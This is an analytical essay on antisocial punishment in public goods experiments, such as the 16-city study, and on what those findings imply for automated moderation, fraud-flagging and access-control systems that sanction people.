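# Antisocial punishment and AI systems with the power to sanction people

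## What antisocial punishment is, and where AI systems impose sanctions

Antisocial punishment is the punishment of someone who has cooperated as much as the punisher, or more. Economists know it from laboratory experiments in which people can spend their own money to reduce what others earn. Many participants punish people who take from the group and give little, but some punish the people who give most. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment in 16 cities and found antisocial punishment in all of them, though far more in some than in others.

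Software can now impose a sanction, meaning any penalty for conduct, without a person's involvement. It removes posts, suspends accounts, stops benefit payments and refuses people entry. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). An enforcement system is software that decides, or in practice settles, whether a person receives a sanction. If such a system reproduced the laboratory pattern, it would penalise the people who keep the rules or help to uphold them, giving them a reason to stop. A fault in an enforcement system also reaches everyone under it, whereas one hostile player in an experiment can hurt only three others.

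Researchers have observed antisocial punishment in people. Whether anything that deployed software does counts as antisocial punishment depends on exactly what the experiments measure.

### The public goods game

The standard experiment is the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide, at the same time, how many to keep and how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever contributed it, so a contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to its contributor. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and only 20 if all four keep everything, but a player always earns more by keeping tokens, whatever the others do.

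Herrmann and colleagues then let the players see one another's contributions and assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. A point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. A player's earnings in a round are thus:

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (all contributions) − points assigned − 3 × points received

Suppose three players each give 20 tokens and a fourth gives 0. The pot holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The contributors end with 24, and the free rider, a player who contributes little and still draws on the pot, ends with 44. Each contributor then spends 3 tokens on punishing the free rider. The contributors drop to 21, while the free rider receives nine points, loses 27 tokens and drops to 17. The free rider would have ended with 32 tokens under full cooperation, so free riding had gained 12 tokens, and five points would have been enough to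 make it a losing choice.

Punishment reduces the group's total from 116 tokens to 80, which is what the four players would have had if nobody had contributed. The group can recover this loss only if punishment raises contributions in later rounds. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. They found that punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

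The game lasts ten rounds with the same four people, so the free rider can respond to being punished. Suppose the second round also begins with three contributions of 20 and one of 0, but the contributors don't punish the free rider. The experimenters keep punishers anonymous, so the free rider does not know who imposed the earlier punishment, but the high contributors are the obvious suspects. The free rider spends 3 tokens punishing each of them, which costs 9 tokens in total and leaves the free rider with 35. Each contributor loses 9 tokens and ends with 15, which is 5 fewer than if nobody had contributed. A contributor who concludes that contributing or punishing free riders led to this loss will give less next time or stop punishing free riders, and either choice makes high contributions harder to sustain.

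### Three different failures

The free rider's second-round attack is both antisocial punishment and revenge. Outside the laboratory, one can occur without the other, and a third fault, bad calibration, can look like either.

Antisocial targeting occurs when better conduct brings more sanctions. For example, a neighbourhood forum's software might treat every report a member files as a sign of quarrelling, and so suspend spam reporters more often than spammers. This can happen without any hostility. The targeting slope is the change in sanctions received for each unit of better conduct. It should be negative, since a positive slope means that cooperators are sanctioned more heavily. In the first round above, the free rider received nine points and each contributor none, and their contributions differed by 20 tokens, so the slope was −0.45 points per token. In the second round, each contributor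 received three points and the free rider none, so the slope was +0.15.

A sanction is retaliatory if the punisher imposes it because the target earlier punished, criticised, reported or refused them. A building manager who switches off a tenant's key card because the tenant complained to the city about the lift has retaliated, even if the tenant is also behind on the rent. People can therefore retaliate against both good and bad conduct. Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely explanation for most antisocial punishment in their data, but they list other possible explanations, including a desire for dominance and suspicion of people who seem too generous.

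In miscalibrated sanctioning, the frequency or severity of sanctions doesn't match the evidence or the offence, but no grudge is involved. For example, a parking camera that misreads muddy number plates fines drivers who have paid. A parking operator that charges the same for two minutes over the limit as for two days identifies the offence correctly but sets a penalty that doesn't reflect its seriousness.

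Badly calibrated software can harm many compliant people even when it is more likely to sanction rule-breakers. Suppose a platform has a million users, 1% of whom break a rule, and its software sanctions 60% of the rule-breakers and 2% of everyone else. The 2% is the false positive rate, the share of compliant people whom the software wrongly flags or sanctions. The software sanctions 6,000 rule-breakers and 19,800 compliant users, so more than three quarters of those it penalises did nothing wrong. This is a serious problem, but it isn't antisocial punishment, because a rule-breaker is still thirty times as likely to be sanctioned as a compliant user.

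This is also why one wrongful sanction demonstrates neither antisocial targeting nor retaliation. In *Your Own Record Will Not Save You* (September 2026), Illingworth described posting a TikTok video that warned about a trend of sinister clips showing a storybook character outside homes and schools, some of them with threats. TikTok removed the video for violating its guidelines. Illingworth thinks the system correctly detected threats against schools and children but wrongly treated the video as a violation, and does not know whether a person ever watched it. Someone upholding a rule had received the penalty for breaking it, but estimating a slope requires comparing at least two data points. If TikTok removed nearly all of the threatening clips and a few of the warnings, this was an ordinary false positive. If it removed the warnings and left the threats, the slope was positive. The one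 removal is consistent with both. A finding of retaliation would require evidence that TikTok would have left the same video up had it come from someone with no history of criticising the company.

### What does not carry over from player to enforcement system

The laboratory definition compares the target's contribution with the punisher's. An enforcement system has no tokens to put in a common pot, so the definition, taken literally, would treat its contribution as zero. Every person would then have contributed at least as much as the system, and every sanction would count as antisocial, including the suspension of a swindler.

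Some experimenters compare the target's contribution with the group's average instead of with the punisher's contribution. Even in the laboratory, this choice affects which acts count as antisocial. Suppose four players give 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, for an average of 12.5. If the player who gave 5 punishes the player who gave 10, the act is antisocial when judged against the punisher's contribution but not when judged against the average. The reverse is true if the player who gave 20 punishes the player who gave 15. The average can be used even when the punisher doesn't take part, but it works poorly outside the laboratory when the average person is breaking the rules, as on a road where most drivers speed.

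An enforcement system has to measure conduct against a rule, so a cooperator is someone who keeps the rule or helps to uphold it. But people dispute rules, a difficulty that doesn't arise in the game, where everyone agrees what a token is worth to the pot. A platform whose terms forbade criticism of the platform could enforce them without error and show a perfectly negative slope, while silencing people whose criticism helped everyone else. So an auditor has to examine the rule as well as the software that applies it.

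Another difference is that players in the game see exactly what each of the others gave, while an enforcement system infers conduct from signals that may be wrong or incomplete. A player who punishes the top contributor has therefore chosen to do so, which is evidence about that player's motives. When software sanctions a cooperator, the first explanation to rule out is a mistake.

A player pays one token to destroy three of another player's, so the player has to be angry enough to give up that token. An automated sanction costs its operator close to nothing unless the customer leaves or a court intervenes. The person sanctioned also cannot assign points in return.

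Herrmann and colleagues end by observing that the damage from antisocial punishment is a further reason why modern societies shun revenge and centralise punishment in the hands of the state. An AI system that enforces rules without taking part in the game has a similar advantage, because it has no motive for revenge. The closer laboratory parallel is therefore third-party punishment, in which an observer whom the conduct did not harm imposes the penalty. However, the people who set the system's thresholds, write its rules or add names to its lists may have grudges, and they can use even a neutral system to retaliate.

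### Moderation, fraud flagging and access control

Enforcement systems work mostly in three roles, which differ in the data the software receives, the penalties it can impose, and who can undo a mistake.

Moderation systems use what people post and how their accounts behave as input. In March, Meta (2026) announced more advanced enforcement software and described how it recognised an attempted account takeover from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. None of these would have alarmed a human reviewer on its own. Penalties range from removing a post to disabling an account. To get a penalty reversed, users first appeal to the platform. Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals of account disablement, but in July *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was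 often through more AI. In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*) requires platforms to reverse an unwarranted measure without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not leave them to automated means alone. Users can also go to an out-of-court settlement body.

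Fraud-flagging software uses records such as declared income, addresses, household members, payments and past claims. It rarely observes the conduct in question, so it estimates how likely that conduct is. Often its only formal power is to raise a flag, after which an official stops a payment, opens an investigation or demands money back. The rules allow the official to overrule the flag and the claimant to appeal to the agency and then to a court. How much these safeguards protect claimants depends on how often officials actually overrule the flags.

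Access control systems compare a face, document, password or score with a list or threshold, then admit or refuse the person. A refusal takes effect at once. A guard or helpdesk, if there is one, may be able to override it, but a complaint that succeeds a month later comes too late for someone who missed a train.

The last two roles raise the question of when software "in practice settles" a case that a person formally decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) faced a version of this question in a dispute over SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that, on this view, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain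 the score, and the lender would be unable to. It also found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU held that where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law.

Lenders refuse a loan more because of a forecast about a person than to punish something the person did, and the judgment concerns only credit scores. But its reasoning also fits a fraud flag that officials almost always follow, or a watchlist match that a guard never questions. Legal protection varies with the basis for the automated decision. If the decision rests on a contract or the person's consent, the person has a right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the outcome. If a statute authorises the decision, as it may for a benefits agency, the statute determines the safeguards.

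### Should machines sanction people at all?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, a team largely from Google DeepMind, ask when people should allow enforcement systems to exist. Most work on these systems takes their existence as given. The team uses "sanction" to mean any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, not only a penalty. Since people already sanction one another and machines, the team asks whether machines should also sanction people.

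Their example is an artificial teacher that has to respond when young children disrupt lessons. They write that the designer must make sure the teacher sanctions in the right context and with the right severity and frequency. They regard reading context as a general weakness of current systems, and cite research on posts by drag queens, which automated tools often scored as highly toxic because the tools detected the insults but missed the affectionate joking around them.

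The sanctions they have in mind are light: explaining the appropriate wording, chiding a user who asks how to cheat in an exam, refusing to answer, or sending the user a private upvote or downvote. They say language models already sanction users this way by pushing back on requests, challenging premises and giving unrequested lectures. That is a fair description of how chatbots behave, but stopping a payment is a much heavier penalty, and the case for gentle correction in a classroom does not justify it.

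They worry most about legitimacy, meaning whether the less powerful see the acts of the more powerful as appropriate. At a minimum, they argue, sanctions in both directions would need "a robustly designed and implemented governance structure" to determine what the machines should sanction. As an example of the danger, they imagine a law requiring every language model to sanction impolite speech. They find this prospect "relatively dystopian" for liberal democracies but concede that other societies might not see it that way. They also take seriously the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that elected governments may legitimately try to change norms, as campaigns against smoking do. Still, they remain uneasy and suggest looking for ways to make such tinkering with norms harder.

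Their minimum covers who writes the rule. It would catch the platform that bans criticism of itself, but not the forum software that suspends the members who report spam, because that rule is sound but misapplied. Catching the misapplication requires someone who compares the sanctions with the conduct and can reverse them. Leibo and colleagues come closest to this when they discuss machines that learn norms from one another. They warn that those norms might drift away from human values if people could not sanction the machines in turn, though they report no system in which this has happened.

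## Experiments in which people punish cooperators

Economists became interested in costly punishment because it seemed to solve the free-rider problem. In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported that people would pay to punish free riders they would never meet again, and that contributions rose when punishment was possible. *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), a review of the research that followed, explains that Fehr and Gächter called such punishment altruistic because the punisher pays for it while the free rider's later partners benefit. "Altruistic" describes the effect of the punishment rather than the motive, which seems to have been anger at cheats.

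A few early experiments, the first in 1992, recorded punishment of cooperators, but most researchers paid it little attention. They worked mainly in the United States and Western Europe, where such punishment later turned out to be unusually rare.

### The same game in 16 cities

Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know whether people in different societies cooperate and punish differently. They recruited 1,120 undergraduates who were similar in age, mostly middle class, and usually strangers to one another. Each group of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it.

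Players punished free riders to a similar degree almost everywhere, and the differences between cities were only weakly significant. In Boston, for example, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had given up to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens when the shortfall was larger. Antisocial punishment varied far more. It was very low in some cities, while in others players punished people who had given as much as they had, or more, as harshly as they punished free riders. According to *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014), antisocial punishment's share of all punishment ranged from 6% in Melbourne to 48% in Muscat.

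The table lists the cities from the most antisocial punishment to the least, with average contributions in tokens out of 20.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
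| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, Seoul was the only one where the option to punish raised average contributions by more than 2.4 tokens. In each of the other eight cities, contributions rose by at least 5.3 tokens. Students in Melbourne contributed the least without punishment and almost three times as much with it. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston. The gap between the most and least cooperative cities was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it.

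Punishment had less effect on free riders in cities with more antisocial punishment. For each city, Herrmann and colleagues estimated how much below-average contributors raised their next contribution for every deduction point they received. This effect had a correlation of −0.87 with the city's level of antisocial punishment. They suggest that free riders have less reason to contribute more if they expect to be punished anyway, and that people may also differ in how ashamed they feel when punished for giving little.

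The relationship also holds across groups. Where a group's average antisocial punishment was one point higher, its members contributed 2.2 tokens less in the remaining rounds, allowing for how much they gave at the start. When Herrmann and colleagues also allowed for differences between cities, the difference fell to 1.3 tokens but remained highly significant. National culture therefore can't explain the whole relationship, although groups in the same city may still differ in ways that affect both punishment and contributions.

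### What 16 student samples can show

Herrmann and colleagues tried to explain the differences between cities with two measures of the surrounding society. The first was the strength of civic norms, based on survey questions about whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified. The second was an index of the rule of law, which covers the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts. Students punished cooperators less in countries with stricter civic norms and a stronger rule of law, and each link remained significant when the regression included both measures. Students also punished free riders more harshly where civic norms were stricter, but this punishment had no significant link with the rule of law.

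The regression with both measures covers 19,850 opportunities for antisocial punishment, but the 16 cities lie in only 15 countries, so each measure has at most 15 different values. The standard errors account for players in the same group influencing one another, but not for students in the same country resembling one another for reasons unrelated to either measure, so the links are probably less certain than they look.

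Sylwester and colleagues note that antisocial punishment was also lower in richer and more democratic countries, and higher in countries with greater inequality of power and stronger ties within close groups. These characteristics overlap so much that 16 samples are too few to separate them. The students sampled may also not be representative of their countries. In Gächter and Herrmann's later study of urban and rural Russia, people with a university degree punished cooperators more than people without one.

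The design of the game can matter as much as the country. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment in Beijing in which pairs of students could cooperate, defect or punish in each round. The students punished often and indiscriminately, and the option to punish did not raise cooperation. In the 16-city experiment, however, students in Chengdu punished cooperators only slightly more than students in Boston did, and contributions in Chengdu rose substantially. The table shows that the same power to punish, under the same rules, can nearly double contributions in one population and have no effect in another, but it is not a ranking of nations.

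### Do the best contributors fare worst?

Antisocial punishment can be common even when people who contribute more are not punished more. Suppose four players give 2, 3, 15 and 18 tokens. If the player who gave 2 punishes the player who gave 3, the punishment counts as antisocial, even though its target was nearly a free rider.

*Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) reanalysed the 16-city data by the target's absolute contribution. In 14 cities, people who gave more received less punishment, generally 0.05 to 0.10 points less for each extra token. A player who gave all 20 tokens could expect one to two points less punishment than a player who gave nothing. In Riyadh and Muscat, contributions had no significant relationship with punishment received. Andrews found no city where giving more was associated with receiving more punishment. The evidence suggests that even where people punished cooperators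 most, cooperating failed to protect them rather than making them the main targets.

An overall slope can still hide how often the most generous players are punished. In *‘Altruistic’ and ‘antisocial’ punishers are one and the same*, Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014) divided the same data into contributions below, at and above the group's median. Players used 46% of their opportunities to punish low contributors, 8% of those to punish median contributors and 18% of those to punish high contributors. High contributors were thus punished more than twice as often as median contributors, but much less often than low contributors.

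Groups of four make it hard to distinguish a generous player from the most generous one, so Kuběna and colleagues ran a Czech experiment with groups of 12. Higher contributors generally received much less punishment, but within the top quarter of contributions, punishment rose with the amount contributed. The highest contributors received an average of 0.31 penalty marks, compared with 0.16 for others above the median. Those who contributed far more than the rest received an average of 0.47. This was still well below the average of about 1.6 marks across all players, but the safest contribution was slightly below the highest.

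### Revenge

People may punish cooperators out of revenge or rivalry. Enforcement software that takes no part in the game has no reason for either, but it could still punish cooperators if it punishes often and does a poor job of telling them apart from free riders.

Herrmann and colleagues tested for revenge by asking whether players punished cooperators more after being punished in the previous round. They did, after controlling for contributions. The effect was significant at the 1% level in seven cities, weakly significant in two, positive but not significant in six, and negative but not significant in one. Players who took revenge on high contributors, the people they were most likely to suspect, often punished someone who had not punished them. Andrews found that free riders also punish free riders, and that in many cities people who contributed more were no more likely to punish.

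Other experiments let players retaliate openly. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players learned who had punished them and could punish that person in return. The threat of retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without any punishment. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports that cooperation declined both in groups that stayed together and in groups whose members changed.

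Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman gave players a similar opportunity in 2006 but told them only how much punishment they had received, not who had punished them. They reported that 20% or more of all punishments typically went to the highest contributor in the group. According to Kuběna and colleagues, the possibility of counter-punishment in these two experiments substantially reduced antisocial punishment in the first stage, but antisocial punishment in the counter-punishment stage offset the reduction. Players seem to have held back when others could retaliate, then punished cooperators when it was safer.

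Players cannot take revenge in a game played only once. Gächter and Herrmann used one-shot games in Russia and Switzerland and still found substantial antisocial punishment among Russians, though little among the Swiss. The players accurately predicted how much there would be. Sylwester and colleagues recount that the option to punish raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Russia, mostly because the highest contributors there gave less, presumably expecting to be punished.

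Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, expected a similar contrast between students in the United States and Britain and students in Morocco and Turkey, but found little difference in antisocial punishment. Their British and Turkish participants came from universities in Nottingham and Istanbul, two cities where Herrmann and colleagues had found very different levels of antisocial punishment in the repeated game. British and American students still contributed more, because they expected more from others.

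Revenge and its anticipation could explain why the gap between Nottingham and Istanbul appeared over ten rounds but not in a single round. The comparison is inexact because each of the four samples had only 80 to 106 students after exclusions, and a punishment point removed two tokens from its target instead of three. Together with the Russian result, the comparison suggests that revenge increases antisocial punishment in repeated play but isn't necessary for it.

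### Competition for rank

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression by which people compete for status. Their best evidence comes from varying how many tokens the punisher and the target each lose. When a punishment point costs the punisher one token and the target three, the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target. When both lose the same amount, the punisher gains nothing on the target, and when the punisher loses more, the punisher falls back relative to the target. Someone who wants to get ahead of others should therefore punish only when the target loses more.

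Some people punish cooperators even when punishing costs them as much as it costs the target. In a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, however, antisocial punishment disappeared when both sides lost the same amount, while cooperators continued to punish free riders at almost the same rate. In Egas and Riedl's experiment with Dutch speakers, 28% of punishments were antisocial when punishing was cheap, about a fifth when both sides lost the same amount, and 13% when punishing cost three times as much as the damage it caused. In an American experiment by Carpenter, free riders who punished cooperators didn't respond to the price.

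Another test is to let players send reprimands, which convey disapproval without changing anyone's earnings. Masclet and colleagues found that players reprimanded low contributors but not high ones, though they punished high contributors when punishment cost money. Sylwester and colleagues infer that antisocial punishers want to damage the other person's earnings, not to change how that person behaves in future.

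A player who wants to out-earn the others has little reason to single out the highest contributor for punishment. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so before punishment the person who contributes most always earns least in that round. To rise in rank, a player who gave 5 tokens must reduce the earnings of the player who gave nothing, since the player who gave 20 is already behind. Kuběna and colleagues conclude that competition cannot explain why the most generous players receive extra punishment. Competition could be a motive if punishment has already left a free rider with the lowest earnings, as when three contributors punish the same free rider. The free rider can then rise in rank by punishing them back, but someone who only wanted revenge would do the same.

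Rank may also depend on generosity rather than money, so a less generous player may resent the standing that a very generous player gains. In some societies with strong traditions of gift-giving, a small fraction of people refused offers of more than half of a sum of money, though refusing meant that neither side received anything. For example, a person who refused 70 out of 100 would lose 70, while the other person would lose 30. Researchers attributed these refusals to a reluctance to be in the giver's debt.

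### Resentment of do-gooders and dislike of the unusual

In a 2010 experiment by Parks and Stone, which Sylwester and colleagues describe, American participants voted to expel the most selfish members of their group, but also members who contributed a lot and took little. The proposed explanation was that the generous members made the others look selfish by comparison and set a standard they did not want to meet.

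The votes also fit a simpler account, in which people punish anyone who departs from what most people do. Eriksson and colleagues' finding that players punished median contributors least fits it too. The two accounts make different predictions when most people are selfish. A cooperator is then unusual, so someone who dislikes nonconformity should punish the cooperator more, whereas someone who resents being shown up should feel less pressure because plenty of others are selfish too.

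*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 544 and 495 participants. In each round, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner. In this two-person game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A computer made the partners cooperate 60% of the time for half of the participants and 40% for the others, and the researchers truthfully told participants whether most partners would cooperate. After each round, participants could pay up to 3 points to take up to 30 from their partner.

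Cooperative participants punished defectors more when most partners cooperated, as the conformity account predicts. But defecting participants also punished cooperators more when most partners cooperated, the opposite of what it predicts. This happened whether the partners punished defection or couldn't punish. People were also far more likely to punish a defector among cooperators than a cooperator among defectors. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* similarly concludes that observers punish defectors rather than people who violate the norm. Its introduction suggests that earlier work seemed to favour conformity because punishing every defector costs less when defectors are rare.

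Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defecting is more embarrassing when nearly everyone else cooperates, and that people punish cooperators for causing the embarrassment. They didn't measure embarrassment, and the effect on antisocial punishment was small. They also concede that most evidence for conformity comes from public goods games, where larger groups may create more pressure to conform. Resentment is therefore the better explanation in pairs, but neither explanation has been ruled out in groups of four.

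Antisocial punishment was lower when most partners defected, the opposite of what we would expect if selfish surroundings made people punish cooperators. Philippsen and colleagues think the correlation across cities between antisocial punishment and low cooperation may instead arise because antisocial punishment reduces cooperation.

### Mistakes, encouragement and frequent punishers

Eriksson and colleagues reject confusion as a general explanation for punishing cooperators. Some players may misunderstand the game and assign points at random, but random punishment would hit median contributors as often as anyone else. Players also couldn't mistake who had contributed, except in experiments where the reports of contributions are wrong, which raise a separate problem.

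Some punishment that counts as antisocial may be meant to raise contributions. A player who gave 10 tokens may punish another who gave 10 in the hope that both will give 20. Herrmann and colleagues note that in most cities antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose, which is what this motive would produce. Sylwester and colleagues add that in 12 of the 16 cities, people who received antisocial punishment did not go on to contribute less. Targets who don't know who punished them may assume that it was a cooperator and that they deserved it. The hope of raising contributions cannot explain punishment of someone who already gives everything.

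Eriksson and colleagues also asked whether the people who punish cooperators are different from the people who punish free riders. In all 16 cities, players who punished low contributors more often than others in their group did also tended to punish high contributors more often, with an average within-group correlation of 0.29. How often players punished free riders was unrelated to how much they themselves contributed when punishment was impossible.

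They then ran an experiment with 160 participants in Sweden. In one version, another member of the group decided how much of a player's money went into the pot. A high contribution still helped the group, but at that player's expense. Players now punished the person who decided for them more often for a high contribution than for a low one. Many of these players had seemed to be defending cooperation in the ordinary game. Of those who had punished low contributors but never high ones in that game, 60% punished at least one high contribution made on their behalf, and 37% punished a low one.

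Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, sorted the players in the 16-city data by how they punished. They set aside the 17.7% who never punished and put 30.3% in a type that punishes both free riders and cooperators. Their 2019 working paper of the same title had divided the whole population into two types and put 35.3% in this one. The rest punished only free riders. Neither version has a type that punishes only cooperators.

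The Czech players who punished top contributors also punished people who gave little. Sylwester and colleagues cite a comparison of American and Romanian students in which the Romanians often punished both cooperators and non-cooperators. A typical antisocial punisher therefore seems to punish readily and distinguish poorly between the two. Revenge, rivalry or resentment may decide whom they punish in a particular case, but there is much less evidence that they are hostile to cooperation itself.

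### Later tests and life outside the laboratory

The basic finding has held up in several later experiments, though not in every setting. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, again found that antisocial punishment damaged cooperation in Southern Europe under the standard rules. In a second game, where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially, participants used less of it, and groups ended up better off. This may be because punishing a high contributor gains the punisher little in such a game, although their comparison doesn't isolate that reason.

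Alsobay and colleagues provide the broadest test of punishment in public goods games, but they did not report separately how much of it fell on cooperators. In their main set of experiments, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. After subtracting the cost of punishment, however, groups did worse with the option than without it. Their score fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on an index where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything. The most important condition was whether players could communicate. Punishment was more beneficial when they could, and longer games improved its results only in that case.

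One objection is that antisocial punishment is an artefact of anonymous laboratory games. In the 16-city experiment, strangers could punish one another but couldn't talk or find out who had punished them. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that conversation may reduce arbitrary and retaliatory punishment by letting groups agree on what deserves it. If they are right, the 16-city experiment probably overstates how much antisocial punishment would occur among colleagues or neighbours who can talk. Anonymity is a less convincing explanation, because when Nikiforakis revealed who had punished whom, participants retaliated openly and cooperated less.

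Some experiments have studied punishment in communities where the participants' real relationships matter. In Papua New Guinea, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr recruited members of two distinct social groups for a test of third-party punishment. One person divided a sum of money with another, and an observer with no stake in the money could pay to punish the divider. According to Sylwester and colleagues, antisocial punishment was most common when the observer and the recipient belonged to the same group and the divider was an outsider.

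There is much less evidence from daily life. Molho and colleagues (2024) cite detailed ethnographic accounts of punishment among farmers, foragers and herders in Papua New Guinea, southern Africa, Indonesia and East Africa. These accounts describe how communities respond to people who break norms, and rarely allow comparisons between societies. To demonstrate antisocial punishment, a field study would also have to record how often people who keep the norms are punished.

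In the blog post *Anti-social Punishment*, a Slovak writer recalls that under communism many people felt entitled to take state property, and anyone who reported them risked ostracism. The informer was upholding the law and suffered for it, much like a high contributor in Athens or Muscat. But the neighbours thought the informer had harmed the community. They did not regard state property as a common good, because the benefits of contributing to it tended to be lost in the bureaucracy.

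## Experiments with mistaken information and appointed punishers

Some experimenters have made the public goods game more like real enforcement systems by giving players false reports of one another's contributions or by letting only one person punish.

### Punishing on unreliable evidence

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), ran a noisy version of the game in Bonn with 192 participants, mostly students, in groups of four. After each contribution, the other players' screens showed either the true amount or a random false one. The reports were correct 100% of the time for some groups, 90% for others, and 50% for the rest. The players knew these odds, and the computer drew each observer's report separately. Any false report about a player who had given all 20 tokens made that player look less generous. At 90% accuracy, such a player had a 27% chance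 in any round of looking less generous to at least one of the other three. At 50% accuracy, the chance was 88%.

Players punished more when reports could be false. The researchers had expected doubt to make people hold back, in line with the legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Players assigned an average of 0.28 points per opportunity when reports were always correct, 0.36 when 90% were correct and 0.46 when half were, though only the difference between 0.28 and 0.46 was significant. When half the reports were false, players punished about twice as often, on 25% of opportunities instead of 13%, but slightly less severely each time.

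More contributors were punished when half the reports were false because players punished more people while knowing less about them. Hostility to generous people does not explain the increase. With accurate reports, players who punished someone more generous than themselves punished more heavily the more that person had given. This pattern disappeared when half the reports were false. Players instead punished small differences much more, and their punishment depended less on what the reports showed.

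For each punishment point received, players who had given less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while those who had given the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5. These reactions did not differ significantly with the accuracy of the reports, so players don't seem to have excused penalties that might have been based on false reports. When players could punish, average contributions were 11.3 tokens with half the reports false, compared with 16.8 when all were correct. The 11.3 tokens were not significantly more than the 8.8 given by groups with equally poor reports and no way to punish. The groups without punishment earned more, averaging 35.3 tokens per player per round, compared with 31.2 for those that could punish. Each player would have had 30 tokens if nobody had contributed or punished.

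Even one false report in ten removed much of the benefit of punishment. Contributions stayed almost as high as with perfect information, but over the last five rounds groups achieved only 44% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 69% when reports were always correct. The 44% was not significantly better than what groups achieved without punishment.

Grechenig and colleagues conclude that high standards of proof are worth having even if they sometimes rule out sanctions. They also reject punishing doubtful cases more lightly, as their players did, because light penalties did little to change free riders' behaviour and still discouraged contributors. The same objection applies to software that imposes a small penalty when it is fairly unsure and a large one when it is confident. But the experiment did not test a standard of proof directly, because players could either punish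 on any evidence or not punish at all.

Observers with no stake may pay more attention to the evidence. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, third parties decided whether to punish someone who might have taken from another player. The quality of the evidence affected how often they punished, but the size of the sanction did not, so they did not require better evidence before imposing a heavier penalty.

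### When every mistake is a false accusation

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied recording errors that could only harm contributors. In their experiment, 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, contributing either all 20 tokens or nothing each round. In the noisy version, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing on the public record as no contribution, while failures to contribute were always recorded correctly.

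The table gives average contributions and earnings per round, in tokens.

| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% false | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary (1 token removes 3) | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong (1 token removes 6) | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With false records, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but left players about three tokens poorer per round than no punishment. This loss was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison of group averages. Earnings had levelled off by the second half of the game, so more rounds would probably not have reversed the loss.

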